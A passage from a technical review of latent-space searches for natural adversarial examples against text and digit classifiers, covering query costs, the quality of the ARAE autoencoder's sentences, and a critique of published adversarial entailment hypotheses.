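| 2 | 0 to 0.40 | 0.29 | 0 and 0.29 |
| 3 | 0 to 0.29 | 0.27 | 0 and 0.27 |
| 4 | 0 to 0.27 | none | 0.135 and 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.135 to 0.27 | none | 0.203 and 0.27 |
| 6 | 0.203 to 0.27 | none | 0.236 and 0.27 |
| 7 | 0.236 to 0.27 | none | 0.253 and 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.253 to 0.27 | none | 0.262 and 0.27 |

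After round 8 and 800 queries, the gap is about 0.008, so the opening stage ends. If B is 5, the closing stage then samples five shells, each 0.01 wide, working inward from 0.27 to 0.22. If none of them contains a flip, the search returns the flip at 0.27 after 13 rounds and 1,300 queries. An iterative search that ended at 0.27 would have needed 27 rounds and 2,700 queries.

A late success makes the closing stage longer because it restarts the count of failures. If the fourth inward shell contained a flip at 0.235, five more empty shells after it would bring the total to 17 rounds, or 1,700 queries.

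### The fourfold speedup

Zhengli Zhao and colleagues report that the hybrid search finds similar adversaries four times faster than the iterative search. They don't say whether they measured time or queries, or whether the figure applies to images, text or both. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* repeats the figure without a breakdown.

The saving should depend strongly on the distance, because the number of outward shells grows in proportion to Δz, while the number of halvings grows only with its logarithm. The table below applies the trace's pattern to the 2018 mean distances. It assumes three rounds that find a nearer flip, then as many empty halvings as the distance requires, then five empty inward shells.

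| Target classifier | Mean distance | Iterative rounds | Hybrid rounds | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-vector average | 0.12 | 12 | 12 | 1.0 |
| LSTM | 0.14 | 14 | 12 | 1.2 |
| TreeLSTM | 0.26 | 26 | 13 | 2.0 |
| Random forest (digits) | 1.24 | 124 | 15 | 8.3 |
| LeNet (digits) | 1.61 | 161 | 16 | 10.1 |

On these assumptions, the hybrid search saves no queries for the easiest entailment classifier but many for digits. A fourfold speedup could be an average over both tasks, or a result for digits alone with a larger B. With B at 20, the ratio for the random forest would be about 4. The text searches alone seem unlikely to have produced a fourfold speedup, since even with B at zero the opening stage would need seven or eight rounds, while the iterative search needs 12 to 26.

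*Benchmarking Search Algorithms for Generating NLP Adversarial Examples* describes a further problem with many comparisons of search methods. Researchers who propose a new method often change the search space at the same time, so a higher success rate may come from either change. The paper, by the developers of TextAttack, an open-source toolkit for attacks on language models, treats the query budget as a third element to study. The two procedures here can share a noise space, a generator and a target classifier, which removes the ambiguity about the search space.

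The hybrid search uses fewer queries partly because it tests fewer points near z′, which makes it more likely to overlook a small region of flips close to the original. In the trace, if the lengths are spread evenly over each range, only about 320 of the 1,300 points are nearer than 0.22. An iterative search that got as far as 0.27 would have tested 2,200 points nearer than 0.22. Running both procedures on the same sentences and comparing the distances would show how often the hybrid search misses such a region.

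### Random points in 100 dimensions

The pseudocode gives the range for the length of each random vector but not how to choose a length within it. The 2019 review interprets this as sampling uniformly from the range of magnitudes. A program could do that by choosing a random direction and then a length, with every length in the range equally likely. It could instead choose points uniformly from the region, so that equal volumes are equally likely to receive a point. The choice makes little difference in a shell 0.01 thick but a large difference in a wide ball.

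The volume of a 100-dimensional ball is proportional to the 100th power of its radius, so the points within 90% of the radius from the center make up 0.9¹⁰⁰ of the volume, or about 0.003%. Half of all points chosen uniformly from the ball lie in the outermost 0.7% of the radius.

If the hybrid search chose points this way, the first three rounds of the trace would be practically impossible. With a starting radius of 1, the chance that any of 100 points would lie within 0.40 is about 1 in 10³⁸. Even if every decoded sentence caused a flip, the nearest of 100 points would reduce the radius by only about 5% each round, so going from 1 to 0.27 would take about 25 rounds. Raising the lower limit would do almost nothing, because nearly all the points would already be near the upper limit. The reported speedup suggests that the researchers' program chose lengths evenly, and the trace assumes this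 too.

Choosing lengths evenly spreads the samples across distances from z′, but it doesn't ensure that they cover the possible directions well. A cone with its tip at z′, extending 60 degrees from its axis on every side, contains a quarter of all directions in three dimensions but only about one in 20 million in 100 dimensions. If flips near z′ occurred only inside such a cone, 100 random points would almost certainly miss them.

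A broad boundary is easier to find, but the search still overestimates how far away it is. Suppose the classifier's answer changes at a flat boundary a distance d from z′. A step of length r from z′ crosses the boundary only if r times the cosine of the angle between the step and the shortest path to the boundary is greater than d. In 100 dimensions, a random step is usually nearly perpendicular to that path, and the cosine exceeds 0.23 only about 1% of the time. A round of 100 points therefore averages one flip only when r is about 4.3 times d.

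The iterative search tries many shells, so it has some chance of succeeding earlier. Its first flip typically comes at three to four times the true distance. With the digit settings (5,000 points per round in 64 dimensions), the first flip comes at about twice the true distance.

Real boundaries may not be flat, particularly for text, but the calculation shows that Δz depends on N and the number of dimensions as well as on the classifier. Distances for text and digits are therefore not directly comparable. Even with the same classifier and sentence, two runs with different random vectors can give different distances.

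There is some evidence from images that a better search finds smaller changes. Buzhinsky, Nerinovsky and Tripakis (2020), in *Metrics and methods for robustness evaluation of neural networks with generative models*, followed a classifier's gradient through the latent space of a generative model. They found adversarial changes that were perceptually smaller than those reported from an earlier search with a GAN. This is consistent with random sampling overshooting, although they compared how different the images looked, not latent distances. Their method also needs access to the classifier's internals, so it can't be used on a black box.

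A black-box search could still make better use of the flips it finds. When the hybrid search finds one at 0.40, it keeps only the distance, and its next 100 points scatter in all directions again. It could instead test the midpoint of the line from z′ to the flip, then the midpoint of whichever half contains the change of answer, and so on. If decoding z′ itself leaves the answer unchanged, six queries would locate a change along that line to within 0.01. This wouldn't find a nearer flip in another direction, but it uses far fewer queries than another round of 100.

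The 2019 review also describes the boundary attack, an image attack that makes more use of direction. It starts from an image with a different label and moves toward the original along the boundary between the labels, so each step starts where the last one ended.

A search can also learn from queries that do not flip the classifier's answer. Gibson, Tomlin and Sastry (2026), in *ATLAS-AL*, argue that adversarial regions may occupy so little of a high-dimensional space that unguided exploration is unlikely to find them. Their method fits a model to the results of earlier queries and uses it to choose the next points. It needs the classifier's probabilities, which show whether a point came close to changing the answer. The searches of Zhengli Zhao and colleagues use only the classifier's final answer, so a round with no flips provides no information about where to search next.

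Gibson and colleagues tested their method on artificial functions of 100 variables, with a budget of 650 queries and a target region that filled 5% of the space. On two of the functions, the fitted model correctly recognised only 20% to 23% of the points in the region. A sample of 100 uniformly random points would include at least one from such a region 99.4% of the time, but mapping the region is much harder, and even a few hundred guided queries leave most of it unknown.

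### Whether a search must find an adversary

Neither search is guaranteed to find an adversary, although Zhengli Zhao and colleagues present both as if they were. They are right that the distance to any adversary a search finds is an upper bound on the distance to the nearest one.

The iterative search has no limit on its radius and stops only when it finds a flip, so it would run forever against a classifier that answers "neutral" to everything. It can also miss flips that exist, because it samples each shell once and never returns to it. If flips filled at least some fixed share of every shell, the search would be certain to stop eventually. With a share of 1%, for example, each round of 100 points would find a flip 63% of the time. Neither the generator's training nor the classifier's guarantees such a share.

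A search that keeps moving outward also leaves the region of the noise space where the generator produces natural sentences. After 1,000 rounds without a flip, and 100,000 queries, the search would be adding vectors of length 10 to z′. The sums would typically have a length of about 14, well beyond the lengths near 10 on which the generator was trained. A flip at that distance could easily come from a garbled sentence, so a search guaranteed to find a flip still might not find a natural adversary.

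The hybrid search has the opposite limitation, because it never samples beyond its starting radius. Suppose that radius is 1 and none of the 100 points in the opening round flips the prediction. Each empty round raises the lower limit, and after seven of them the gap is below 0.01. If B is 5 and the five inward shells are also empty, the search has used 1,200 queries without finding an adversary. The user would then have to start again with a larger radius or switch to searching outward.

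The hybrid search can also fail to stop when flips are too easy to find. If the unperturbed decode already changes the classifier's answer, rounds close to z′ nearly always succeed, so the failure count keeps resetting to zero and the radius keeps shrinking without reaching zero. As written, the procedure would never end, but on a real computer it stops once the radius is small enough to round to zero. Checking the unperturbed decode first would avoid this too.

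A failed search does not show that the classifier is robust within the distances searched. If flips filled 3% of a shell, 100 random points would miss them all about 5% of the time, so a round that finds none rules out, with 95% confidence, only flips that fill more than about 3% of the shell. With 5,000 points, the threshold drops to about 0.06%. For text, the 60-degree cone is far too small for either number of points to rule out flips inside it, and such a flip could be nearer than the one the search returns.

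## What measurements of the autoencoder show about its sentences

The decoder generates every sentence that a search uses as a query, so the search depends on how well the decoder works from latent points that don't encode a real sentence, and on whether small steps in the latent space lead to similar sentences. Jake Zhao and colleagues tested both properties when they introduced the ARAE, and other groups later tried the model on other kinds of text. None of these tests used the version with a convolutional encoder that Zhengli Zhao and colleagues trained for their search, so the results apply only partly to that version.

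### Forward and reverse perplexity

Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. If the model gives the i-th of N words the probability p_i, then

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Bigl(-\tfrac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_i\Bigr)$$

A model that gave every word a probability of 1/50 would have a perplexity of 50.

Researchers measure forward perplexity by training a language model on real sentences and testing it on generated ones. A low value suggests the generated sentences are fluent. They measure reverse perplexity by training on generated sentences and testing on real ones, so a low value suggests the generated sentences cover what people write. Jake Zhao and colleagues generated 100,000 sentences from each of three models of the same size and compared them with real SNLI sentences.

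| Source of sentences | Forward | Reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Real sentences | – | 27.4 |
| Language model | 18.8 | 90.6 |
| Plain autoencoder | 87.8 | 97.3 |
| ARAE | 44.3 | 82.2 |

The 27.4 comes from training and testing on separate sets of real sentences, so it can serve as a reference for both columns. The ARAE's sentences are much more predictable than the plain autoencoder's, but less predictable than real captions. The plain autoencoder is a weak baseline because its training doesn't prepare it to generate sentences, so the researchers had to fit a normal distribution to its codes after training to generate any.

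The ARAE had the best reverse perplexity, but all three models scored far from 27.4 and fairly close to one another. The researchers also found reverse perplexity useful for deciding when to stop training, which may have slightly favored the ARAE. The clearest result is the reverse perplexity of 980 with a fixed prior, the sign of collapse mentioned earlier.

Forward perplexity cannot detect that kind of collapse, since a model that repeats one good sentence scores very well. In *SALSA-TEXT*, for example, Gagnon-Marchand, Sadeghi and colleagues (2018) trained an ARAE on news sentences averaging 23 words. Its forward perplexity was 37, the best of the four models they compared, but its reverse perplexity was 8,857. All six of the ARAE samples they print begin with "A man", and most describe a man who is under arrest or accused of something.

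Reverse perplexity catches collapse, but it measures fluency and variety together, so a poor score doesn't show which is lacking. Low perplexity also may not mean that people find a sentence natural. *Evaluating Style Transfer for Text* (Mir, Felbo and colleagues, 2019) compared the perplexity of individual sentences from three models, including the ARAE, with human ratings of naturalness and found no significant correlation.

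*Learning Latent Space Energy-Based Prior Model* (2020) repeats the SNLI figures and adds results for two other collections. The ARAE's forward and reverse perplexities are 165 and 233 on PTB, a standard language-modelling collection, and 158 and 217 on Yahoo text. These are higher than the SNLI figures, but that alone does not show that the sentences are worse, because some texts are harder to predict than others.

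Individual samples can also look odd even when the average scores are decent. The ARAE sentences published by Jake Zhao and colleagues include "A woman is trying on a microscope" and "The man got stolen with young dinner bag". A classifier could easily change its answer on the second sentence, but we would learn little from that.

### Exactness traded for smoothness

In another test, the researchers swapped words within a sentence, encoded the scrambled version and measured the reconstruction error for the original, unscrambled sentence.

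| Model | No swaps | 1 swap | 2 swaps | 3 swaps | 4 swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 1.06 | 4.51 | 6.61 | 9.14 | 9.97 |
| ARAE | 2.19 | 4.07 | 5.39 | 6.86 | 7.47 |

With no swaps, the plain autoencoder is clearly better. Its error corresponds to a typical probability of about 35% for the correct sentence, against 11% for the ARAE. After a single swap, the ARAE does better. With four swaps, the ARAE gives the original sentence a probability of only about 1 in 1,750, but this is still about 12 times what the plain autoencoder gives it.

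In one printed example, the input was "A woman sunglasses wearing". The plain autoencoder produced "A woman sunglasses wearing sunglasses", and the ARAE recovered "A woman wearing sunglasses". In another, the original sentence was "Pets galloping down the street" and the input was "Pets down the galloping street". The plain autoencoder produced another jumble, and the ARAE wrote "Pets congregate down the street near a ravine". Jake Zhao and colleagues point out that the ARAE tends to return a natural sentence, though not necessarily the right one.

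The ARAE starts a search from the wrong sentence more often than a plain autoencoder, which would usually start from the right one. In exchange, more of the points around the ARAE's starting point should decode to readable text, whereas a small step in a plain autoencoder's latent space might produce nonsense.

A readable sentence can still have a different correct label from the original. If the premise is only that some pets are galloping down a street, the version that mentions a ravine no longer follows from it.

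The test is also indirect evidence about the search, because it changes the words and then decodes the new code, while the search changes the noise vector. An encoder could do well on this test by encoding little information about word order, which would be a drawback with pairs like "A dog is chasing a man" and "A man is chasing a dog".

### Moving a sentence on purpose

The offset-vector test is closer to the search because it moves noise vectors. Jake Zhao and colleagues generated a million sentences from the ARAE and used a parser to find each one's subject, main verb and modifier. To change "sleeping" to "walking" in a sentence, they took the average noise vector of the sentences whose main verb was "walking", subtracted the average for "sleeping", and added the difference to the sentence's noise vector.

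They tried six such changes. The share of sentences that changed as intended ranged from 70% for the modifier "several" to 92% for the subject "man". The test was lenient because the researchers drew 100 different sentences from the decoder for each shifted vector and counted a success if any one of them showed the change. If every draw had the same independent chance of success, a chance of 1.2% would be enough to produce the 70% result, and 2.5% the 92% result. A search that decodes each vector once would produce the intended change far less often than in this test.

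The changes also tended to affect more than the one element they were meant to alter. On average, 67% to 80% of the words in a successful output matched the original, so two or three words in a ten-word sentence were new. One published success turns "Some child head a playing plastic with drink" into "Two children playing a head with plastic drink". The starting sentences came from the generator, so the test avoided any error from encoding or inverting a real sentence.

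Shen and colleagues ran a harder version on Yelp reviews. They computed a "tense vector", the difference between the average codes of 100 past-tense and 100 present-tense sentences, then shifted sentences' codes by it and decoded each shifted code once. The ARAE changed the tense correctly 17.2% of the time, compared with 50.3% for their own denoising autoencoder. It turned "had they informed me of the charge i would n't have waited" into "amazing egg of the may i actually!" This test moved codes instead of noise vectors and used different text, so the single decode doesn't account for all of the drop from 70–92% to 17.2%.

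Jake Zhao and colleagues also decoded points along straight lines between two random points. On one line, three consecutive points all produced "A lot of people is outdoors in an urban setting". On another, the output changed in one step from "A man is on a ship path with the woman" to "A man is passing on a bridge with the girl". Repeats and jumps are unavoidable with a finite set of sentences, but the second line shows that the smallest step that changes the sentence can change several words at once.

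### Whether similar sentences are neighbours

Two direct measurements of how the ARAE arranges its codes seem to disagree. In one, Jake Zhao and colleagues took 250 sentences and, for each, 100 others that differed by at most five word edits. The codes of these similar sentences pointed in much more similar directions in the ARAE than in a plain autoencoder. But five edits can replace half of a ten-word caption, and the researchers report no comparison with unrelated sentences, whose codes would also look similar if the ARAE crowded all its codes into one part of the space.

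Shen and colleagues tested whether autoencoders give similar sentences nearby codes. For each Yelp test sentence, they found the ten most similar sentences by edit distance and checked how many also had codes among the nearest to that sentence's code. With the ARAE, fewer than 1% did, so few that the researchers left it off their graph. Even an untrained encoder with random weights did well on this test.

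I would put more weight on the ranking, in the sense that closeness only means something relative to other sentences.

This test doesn't show how the search behaves, though. The search takes small steps from one sentence, and a small region around that sentence's code may decode sensibly even if other real sentences with nearby codes are unrelated to it. Edit distance also ignores meaning, and the test measured distances between codes, not between noise vectors.

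The codes hold information relevant to entailment. Jake Zhao and colleagues trained SNLI classifiers on 28,000 labelled pairs and used the remaining sentences without labels. Accuracy was 57.9% with the labelled pairs alone, 59.9% with a plain autoencoder added and 62.5% with the ARAE instead. The ARAE learned only from unlabelled sentences of fewer than 15 words, so it had less training data than the plain autoencoder.

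### Sentiment transfer

Jake Zhao and colleagues used the ARAE to turn positive Yelp reviews into negative ones and vice versa. They gave it a separate decoder for each sentiment and trained the encoder to leave sentiment out of the code. They tried two values of λ, the weight on matching the encoder's codes to the generator's, and measured overlap with the original review using BLEU, which scores shared words and short phrases from 0 to 100.

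| Model | Sentiment changed | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 59.3% | 37.28 |
| ARAE, λ = 1 | 73.4% | 31.15 |
| ARAE, λ = 10 | 81.8% | 20.18 |

Changing a review's sentiment requires changing some of its words, so some loss of overlap is intended. But BLEU fell by about a third between the two ARAE settings, while the success rate rose by only eight percentage points. One review went from "it has a great atmosphere , with wonderful service" to "it has no taste , with a complete jerk". Crowdworkers gave the λ = 10 model 3.7 out of 5 for similarity, but they were told to judge sentence structure, which that example preserves quite well.

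To account for the intended changes, Mir and colleagues masked sentiment words before comparing texts. They trained the ARAE with λ at 1, 5 and 10, and still found that content preservation and naturalness fell as the change in sentiment grew. The two rival models showed the same trend. At λ = 1, the ARAE turned a complaint about management's "communication with residents" into "highly recommend this place while living in tempe and management". *Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Autoencoders for Unsupervised Text Style Transfer* (2020) also criticises the ARAE for losing sentences' content, though its first example is the "complete jerk" output that Jake Zhao and colleagues had already published.

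The search for adversaries uses a single decoder and doesn't try to remove sentiment, so these numbers don't apply to it directly. But in that search too, pushing the codes harder toward the generator's probably makes them easier to reach from noise and loses some of the detail that distinguishes one sentence from another.

### Good reconstructions and poor samples

Cífka, Alfonseca and colleagues (2018) ran the most thorough independent test, in *Eval all, trust a few, do wrong to none*. They trained several kinds of autoencoder on 200,000 one-sentence news summaries and ran the ARAE twice, once with its default settings and once with settings and training time matched to their other models. Human raters scored 200 sentences per model for each task on a scale from 1 to 5.

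| | ARAE, matched settings | ARAE, default settings |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction BLEU | 72.21 | 18.38 |
| Reconstruction keeps the meaning | 3.35 | 1.48 |
| Reconstruction is fluent | 3.56 | 2.51 |
| Random sample is fluent | 1.68 | 2.08 |

With matched settings, the ARAE had the best reconstruction BLEU of all the models. Raters scored its random samples close to 1, the score for gibberish, compared with 2.69 for samples from an ordinary language model and 4.42 for real sentences. One ARAE sample reads "The skulls program sold its vehicle message to New Ten railways." The ARAE was only slightly behind the language model on an automatic measure equivalent to reverse perplexity, so that measure did not capture most of what the raters noticed.

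The gap between 3.56 and 1.68 matters for the search because every candidate sentence in a search also comes from a generator code. The same decoder produced both sets of sentences, one from encoder codes and the other from generator codes, so the generator was evidently producing codes that the decoder couldn't decode well. Close to the inverted original, a candidate's code should resemble an encoder code, and its sentence may be nearly as fluent as a reconstruction. Farther out, quality could fall toward that of the random samples.

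Shen and colleagues likewise found on Yelp that the ARAE balanced reconstruction and generation no better than the variational and noise-trained autoencoders they compared it with. Shen, Celikyilmaz and colleagues (2019) generated much longer texts, whole Yelp reviews and scientific abstracts, in *Towards Generating Long and Coherent Text with Multi-Level Latent Variable Models*. Of the five models, the ARAE produced the most varied reviews, but garbled sentences can easily produce that sort of variety, and the ARAE's output overlapped least with real text on both collections.

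### Sensitivity to training settings

Cífka and colleagues' two runs of the ARAE differ so much that they can hardly be treated as the same model. With default settings, its reconstructions of news sentences were nearly unrelated to the originals, so a search would have started from the wrong sentence almost every time. Cífka and colleagues suggest that the harder data or the model's sensitivity to its settings could explain its poor samples.

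Gagnon-Marchand and colleagues used the same news collection and got the opposite failure. Their ARAE produced fairly readable sentences about the same few events, whereas the one Cífka and colleagues trained produced varied nonsense. Raters gave the repetitive model the highest fluency of the four in that comparison, 2.85 out of 5, because they judged each sentence separately and could not penalise repetition.

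This makes some of the unfavourable comparisons hard to interpret. *GTAE* (2021), for example, trained the ARAE with its default settings on political text and titles, and suggests that unstable adversarial training may explain why the ARAE preserved content poorly. Better settings might have helped. The defaults have also changed. In June 2018, Jake Zhao and colleagues added the gradient penalty to the code and removed what they call "unnecessary tricks", so anyone who downloads it now trains a somewhat different model from the one in the 2018 adversary paper.

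### Sentence length and subject matter

The favourable results come mostly from short image captions and short Yelp reviews. Shen and colleagues' Yelp sentences had fewer than 16 words. The worst samples come from news, where sentences average about 23 words and mention many names and organisations. The 2018 search used captions of up to ten words, which are a much easier task, so the news results probably make its model look worse than it was.

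Jake Zhao and colleagues collected human ratings of the sentiment-transfer outputs but not of the captions their SNLI model generated, so the evidence that those captions are fluent consists of perplexity and a few printed samples.

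## The published adversaries, read one by one

Zhengli Zhao and colleagues printed six adversarial hypotheses, two for each of their three entailment classifiers. They also printed ten perturbed sentences that weren't part of any attack, and seven English sentences they found by searching against Google Translate. They don't explain how they picked these from the thousands of sentences their searches must have returned, so the examples can show that a result occurs but not how often.

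This section considers whether each adversary is grammatical, whether it means the same as the original, and whether the original's correct label still applies. The paper gives correct labels only for the original pairs, so the labels for changed sentences below are this report's own judgements, as are the similarity scores. A careful reader could dispute one or two of these judgements.

The similarity scores use a scale that Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, proposed for comparing an altered sentence with its original:

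- 0: completely different meanings, or one sentence is meaningless
- 1: same topic, different meaning
- 2: some key information differs
- 3: same key information, different details
- 4: essentially equal meaning, but some wording is unnatural
- 5: essentially equal meaning, and both sentences are well formed

The labels follow SNLI's convention that both sentences describe the same scene. Bowman and colleagues told their workers that dogs can't be running and sitting at once, so two mutually exclusive activities make a contradiction. They add that if the premise mentions a dog lying in the grass, a worker could safely assume that a dog in the hypothesis is the same dog. The annotators agreed least about "neutral", and the judgements here that depend on that label are also the least certain. Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, was 0.77 for contradiction,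 0.72 for entailment and 0.60 for neutral.

### The man at the grill

The first premise is "The man wearing blue jean shorts is grilling", and the original hypothesis is "The man is walking his dog". The correct label is contradiction, which all three classifiers predicted.

| Changed hypothesis | Target classifier | New prediction | Similarity | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The man is walking by the dog. | Word-vector average | Entailment | 2 | Contradiction |
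| The person is walking a dog. | LSTM | Entailment | 3 | Contradiction |
| A man is winning a race. | TreeLSTM | Neutral | 0 | Contradiction |

All three sentences are grammatical, and all three new predictions are wrong. But they are not equally informative.

"The person is walking a dog" is the best adversary of the six. It replaces "man" with "person" and "his" with "a", which only makes the sentence vaguer. If the man is walking his dog, then a person is walking a dog. Nothing in the premise suggests a dog, so "entailment" is wrong even if a reader thinks a man might grill and walk about at the same time. The error may come from how the training captions were written. A worker who needs an entailed caption can take the premise and replace a specific word with a general one, as in the sample caption that turns "dogs" into "animals". A classifier trained on such captions might learn to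 treat general words like "person" as a sign of entailment. Testing "The person is walking his dog" and "The man is walking a dog" separately would show which replacement mattered, but the paper doesn't report either test.

"The man is walking by the dog" changes the meaning more, since walking past a dog isn't walking it. The new prediction is wrong for the same reason as before. The failure is not surprising in such a simple classifier, which averages the vectors of a sentence's words and so ignores their order. It couldn't tell this sentence from "The dog is walking by the man".

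"A man is winning a race" keeps almost nothing of the original except a man doing something. The correct label is still contradiction if "a man" is the man at the grill. SNLI's annotators readily made similar assumptions. For the premise "A black race car starts up in front of a crowd of people" and the hypothesis "A man is driving down a lonely road", all five chose contradiction. So the TreeLSTM made a mistake, though that judgment depends on where the line between contradiction and neutral is drawn.

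The mistake has no obvious connection to the original hypothesis. The TreeLSTM gets about 11% of ordinary test pairs wrong, so anyone who keeps giving it new hypotheses for a premise will soon find an error. An adversary is more informative than a random error when it is so close to a correctly labelled sentence that the difference between the two points to a weakness. "The person is walking a dog" meets this condition, unlike "A man is winning a race".

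This also shows that a change can preserve the label while greatly changing the meaning. A contradiction is easy to preserve because so many sentences contradict any premise. Replacing the hypothesis with "The man is asleep" or "The man is flying a plane" would preserve it too.

### The man among the trees

The second premise is "The man walks among the large trees", and the hypothesis is "The man is lost in the woods". The correct label is neutral, because he may or may not know where he is.

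| Changed hypothesis | Target classifier | Printed predictions | Similarity | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The man is lost at the woods. | Word-vector average | Contradiction → neutral | 4 | Neutral |
| The man is crying in the woods. | LSTM | Neutral → contradiction | 2 | Neutral |
| The man is lost in a bed. | TreeLSTM | Neutral → contradiction | 2 | Contradiction |

"The man is crying in the woods" is fluent, and people can cry while they walk. The correct label is therefore still neutral, and the LSTM is wrong. The change preserves the label but not the meaning, because being lost is different from crying.

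"The man is lost in a bed" is odd but grammatical. A man who is walking among large trees is not in a bed, so the TreeLSTM arguably gives the right answer to both hypotheses. The definition of a natural adversary still counts this as a successful attack. SNLI's workers were writing captions for ordinary photographs, which makes "neutral" less plausible, though one could defend it by imagining a bed in a forest. *Generating Label Cohesive and Well-Formed Adversarial Claims* (2020) describes the same problem in attacks that add fixed trigger words to many inputs. In entailment tasks, the added words also change the meaning, and the model's prediction remains correct.

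If the TreeLSTM had still predicted "neutral" for the man in the bed, it would have been wrong, but the search would have discarded the sentence as a failed attempt because it looks only for changed predictions. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) study such errors in images in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They call them invariance-based adversarial examples, in which the correct label changes but the classifier's prediction stays the same.

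The remaining sentence, "The man is lost at the woods", has an unidiomatic preposition but plainly means the same as the original. Puzzlingly, the table shows the prediction changing from contradiction to neutral, which is the correct label. If the table is right, the classifier mislabeled the original hypothesis, and the search found a version it labeled correctly. That could happen, since the definition of an adversary doesn't depend on the correct label and this classifier gets about 38% of test pairs wrong.

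A misprint seems more likely. Zhao and colleagues write that all the classifiers predict the label correctly, in a passage that introduces the first premise and refers to the appendix for the second. The other two rows for this premise also start at neutral. If somebody swapped the two labels in this row, the classifier went from neutral to contradiction because "in" became "at". That would make the example the closest of the six to a meaning-preserving adversary, and one of the most convincing. If the labels are correct as printed, it exposes no error in the changed sentence.

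Four of the six adversaries expose a clear mistake, "at the woods" exposes one only if the arrow is a misprint, and the man in the bed exposes none. The similarity scores don't predict which adversaries expose a mistake. The crying man and the man in the bed both score 2, but the correct label changes only for the man in the bed. It stays the same for the man winning a race, which scores 0.

*Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) sets a stricter standard. A "semantically equivalent adversary" must mean the same as the original and change the prediction, and the paper starts only from inputs that the model gets right. Every such adversary is therefore a model error, and nobody has to work out a new label. By that standard, "The person is walking a dog" is a borderline case, "at the woods" qualifies if the arrow is a misprint,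 and the other four fail. Singh also co-wrote the natural-adversary paper.

### What lies near a sentence

The ten perturbed sentences come from moving two captions around in the noise space, without a target classifier. Five come from "A man playing an electric guitar on stage". The right-hand column gives the correct label, again a fresh judgement, with the original caption as the premise and the perturbed sentence as the hypothesis.

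| Perturbed sentence | Label with the original as premise |
|---|---|
| A man is playing an electric guitar. | Entailment |
| A man is playing an acoustic guitar. | Contradiction |
| A man is playing an accordion. | Contradiction |
| A man is playing with an electronic device. | Entailment or neutral |
| A man is playing with an elephant. | Contradiction |

Zhao and colleagues describe their perturbations as grammatical and semantically close to the originals. These ten are grammatical, but not all are close in meaning. The acoustic guitar and the accordion belong to the same kind of scene as the original, while the elephant example shares only the original's sentence form.

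Suppose the hypothesis under attack were "A man is playing an electric guitar", with the original caption as the premise. A perfect classifier would predict entailment, then change its prediction as soon as the search reached the sentence about the acoustic guitar. Even a perfect classifier would therefore have natural adversaries of this kind, because the neighbourhood contains sentences with different correct labels.

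The other caption is "Some dogs are running on a deserted beach". Its five neighbours describe dogs running on a grassy field, dogs walking along a path, dogs running down a hill, a single dog running on a grassy field and a single dog running down a trail. All five are still about dogs, but the number of dogs, their activity and their surroundings change.

All ten sentences lose the original setting, which was a beach for one set of five and a stage for the other. This makes it more plausible that the round trip through the networks removed the setting, rather than the added noise. It doesn't prove it, because the paper doesn't report how far these sentences are from their originals or how many sentences they were selected from.

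### The assumption about small steps

Zhao and colleagues defend their assumption that small enough steps keep a sentence in its class by saying that other attacks have the same problem. With the fast gradient sign method, a small change to an image is imperceptible, but a large one can produce a noisy image that might belong to a different class. They point to a digit 8 in their own examples. They add that when their method does change an example's class, the classifier under attack needed a much larger change than others did, so the method still lets researchers compare classifiers.

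The first part of the reply is correct, and later work on images strengthens it. Tramèr and colleagues formally state the common assumption that an attack can change an input x by up to ε without changing its correct label. They tested this on handwritten digits by looking for the smallest change that would make people read a different digit. In one example, they turned a 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels. They made 100 such images for each kind of limit on the change, and counted an image as a success when more than 70% of the human labellers agreed on a new digit.

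| Largest change to any pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1) | Automated | Made by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

Researchers had commonly used these limits in work on digit classifiers. Tramèr and colleagues deliberately searched for changes that would alter the digit, so the percentages don't measure how often ordinary attacks do so. But they do show that a limit can look modest and still let the correct label change. One classifier was proven to keep its correct prediction for 87% of test images under any change within the 0.4 limit. That guarantee held, but the correct labels had changed on many of the altered images within the limit, and the classifier agreed with people on 60% of those from the automated attack and 12% of those made by hand.

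The comparison with images fails for small changes. An attacker can make an invisible change to an image, and the digit 8 shows why to avoid a larger one. But the smallest possible change to a sentence is usually a whole word, which may be the word that the label depends on. Michel and colleagues point out that readers generally notice even a single changed character. In the noise space, the only steps guaranteed to be small enough are those that decode to the same sentence, which are useless for an attack.

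The search also has no ε in the usual sense. An image attack often fixes the maximum step size in advance and tests whether the classifier fails within it, but the iterative search keeps enlarging the step until the prediction flips, even if the correct label has changed by then. The search tends to go farther against a better classifier, which makes the assumption less reliable. The six adversaries fit this pattern, since of the two sentences that fooled or supposedly fooled the TreeLSTM, one abandons the original meaning and the other changes the correct label.

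Entailment adds a further difficulty because whether a change to the hypothesis alters the label depends on the premise. The autoencoder learned from single sentences, and its distances don't depend on the premise. Changing "lost in the woods" to "lost in a bed" changes the label when the man is walking among trees. If the premise were "The man is swimming in the sea", both hypotheses would be contradictions, so the label would stay the same. The distance between the two hypotheses is the same in both cases, so no single radius around the original hypothesis can mark where the label changes for every premise.

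Tramèr and colleagues prove a result that limits how much a better-trained space could help. They call a distance aligned with the correct labels if, from any starting input, every input with the same label is nearer than every input with a different one. Anyone who had such a distance for a task could take one labelled example of each class, give each new input the label of the nearest example, and always be right. Building a perfectly aligned distance is therefore as hard as solving the classification task perfectly.

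The small-step assumption requires only that the label stay the same within some useful distance of the original sentence, and a latent space could satisfy this for most sentences without being perfectly aligned. But the ARAE's training doesn't use entailment labels, so whether its latent space satisfies the assumption is an empirical question. Ribeiro and colleagues, writing a few months after the ICLR paper, say there is "no guarantee" that a neighbour in the latent space is semantically equivalent to the original.

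*Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (2018) tries to replace the assumption with an image generator that takes the intended class as an input. The attacker asks for a digit, such as a 3, and searches for a 3 that the classifier gets wrong. The attack relies on the generator to produce the requested class, so the result doesn't have to be close to an existing image.

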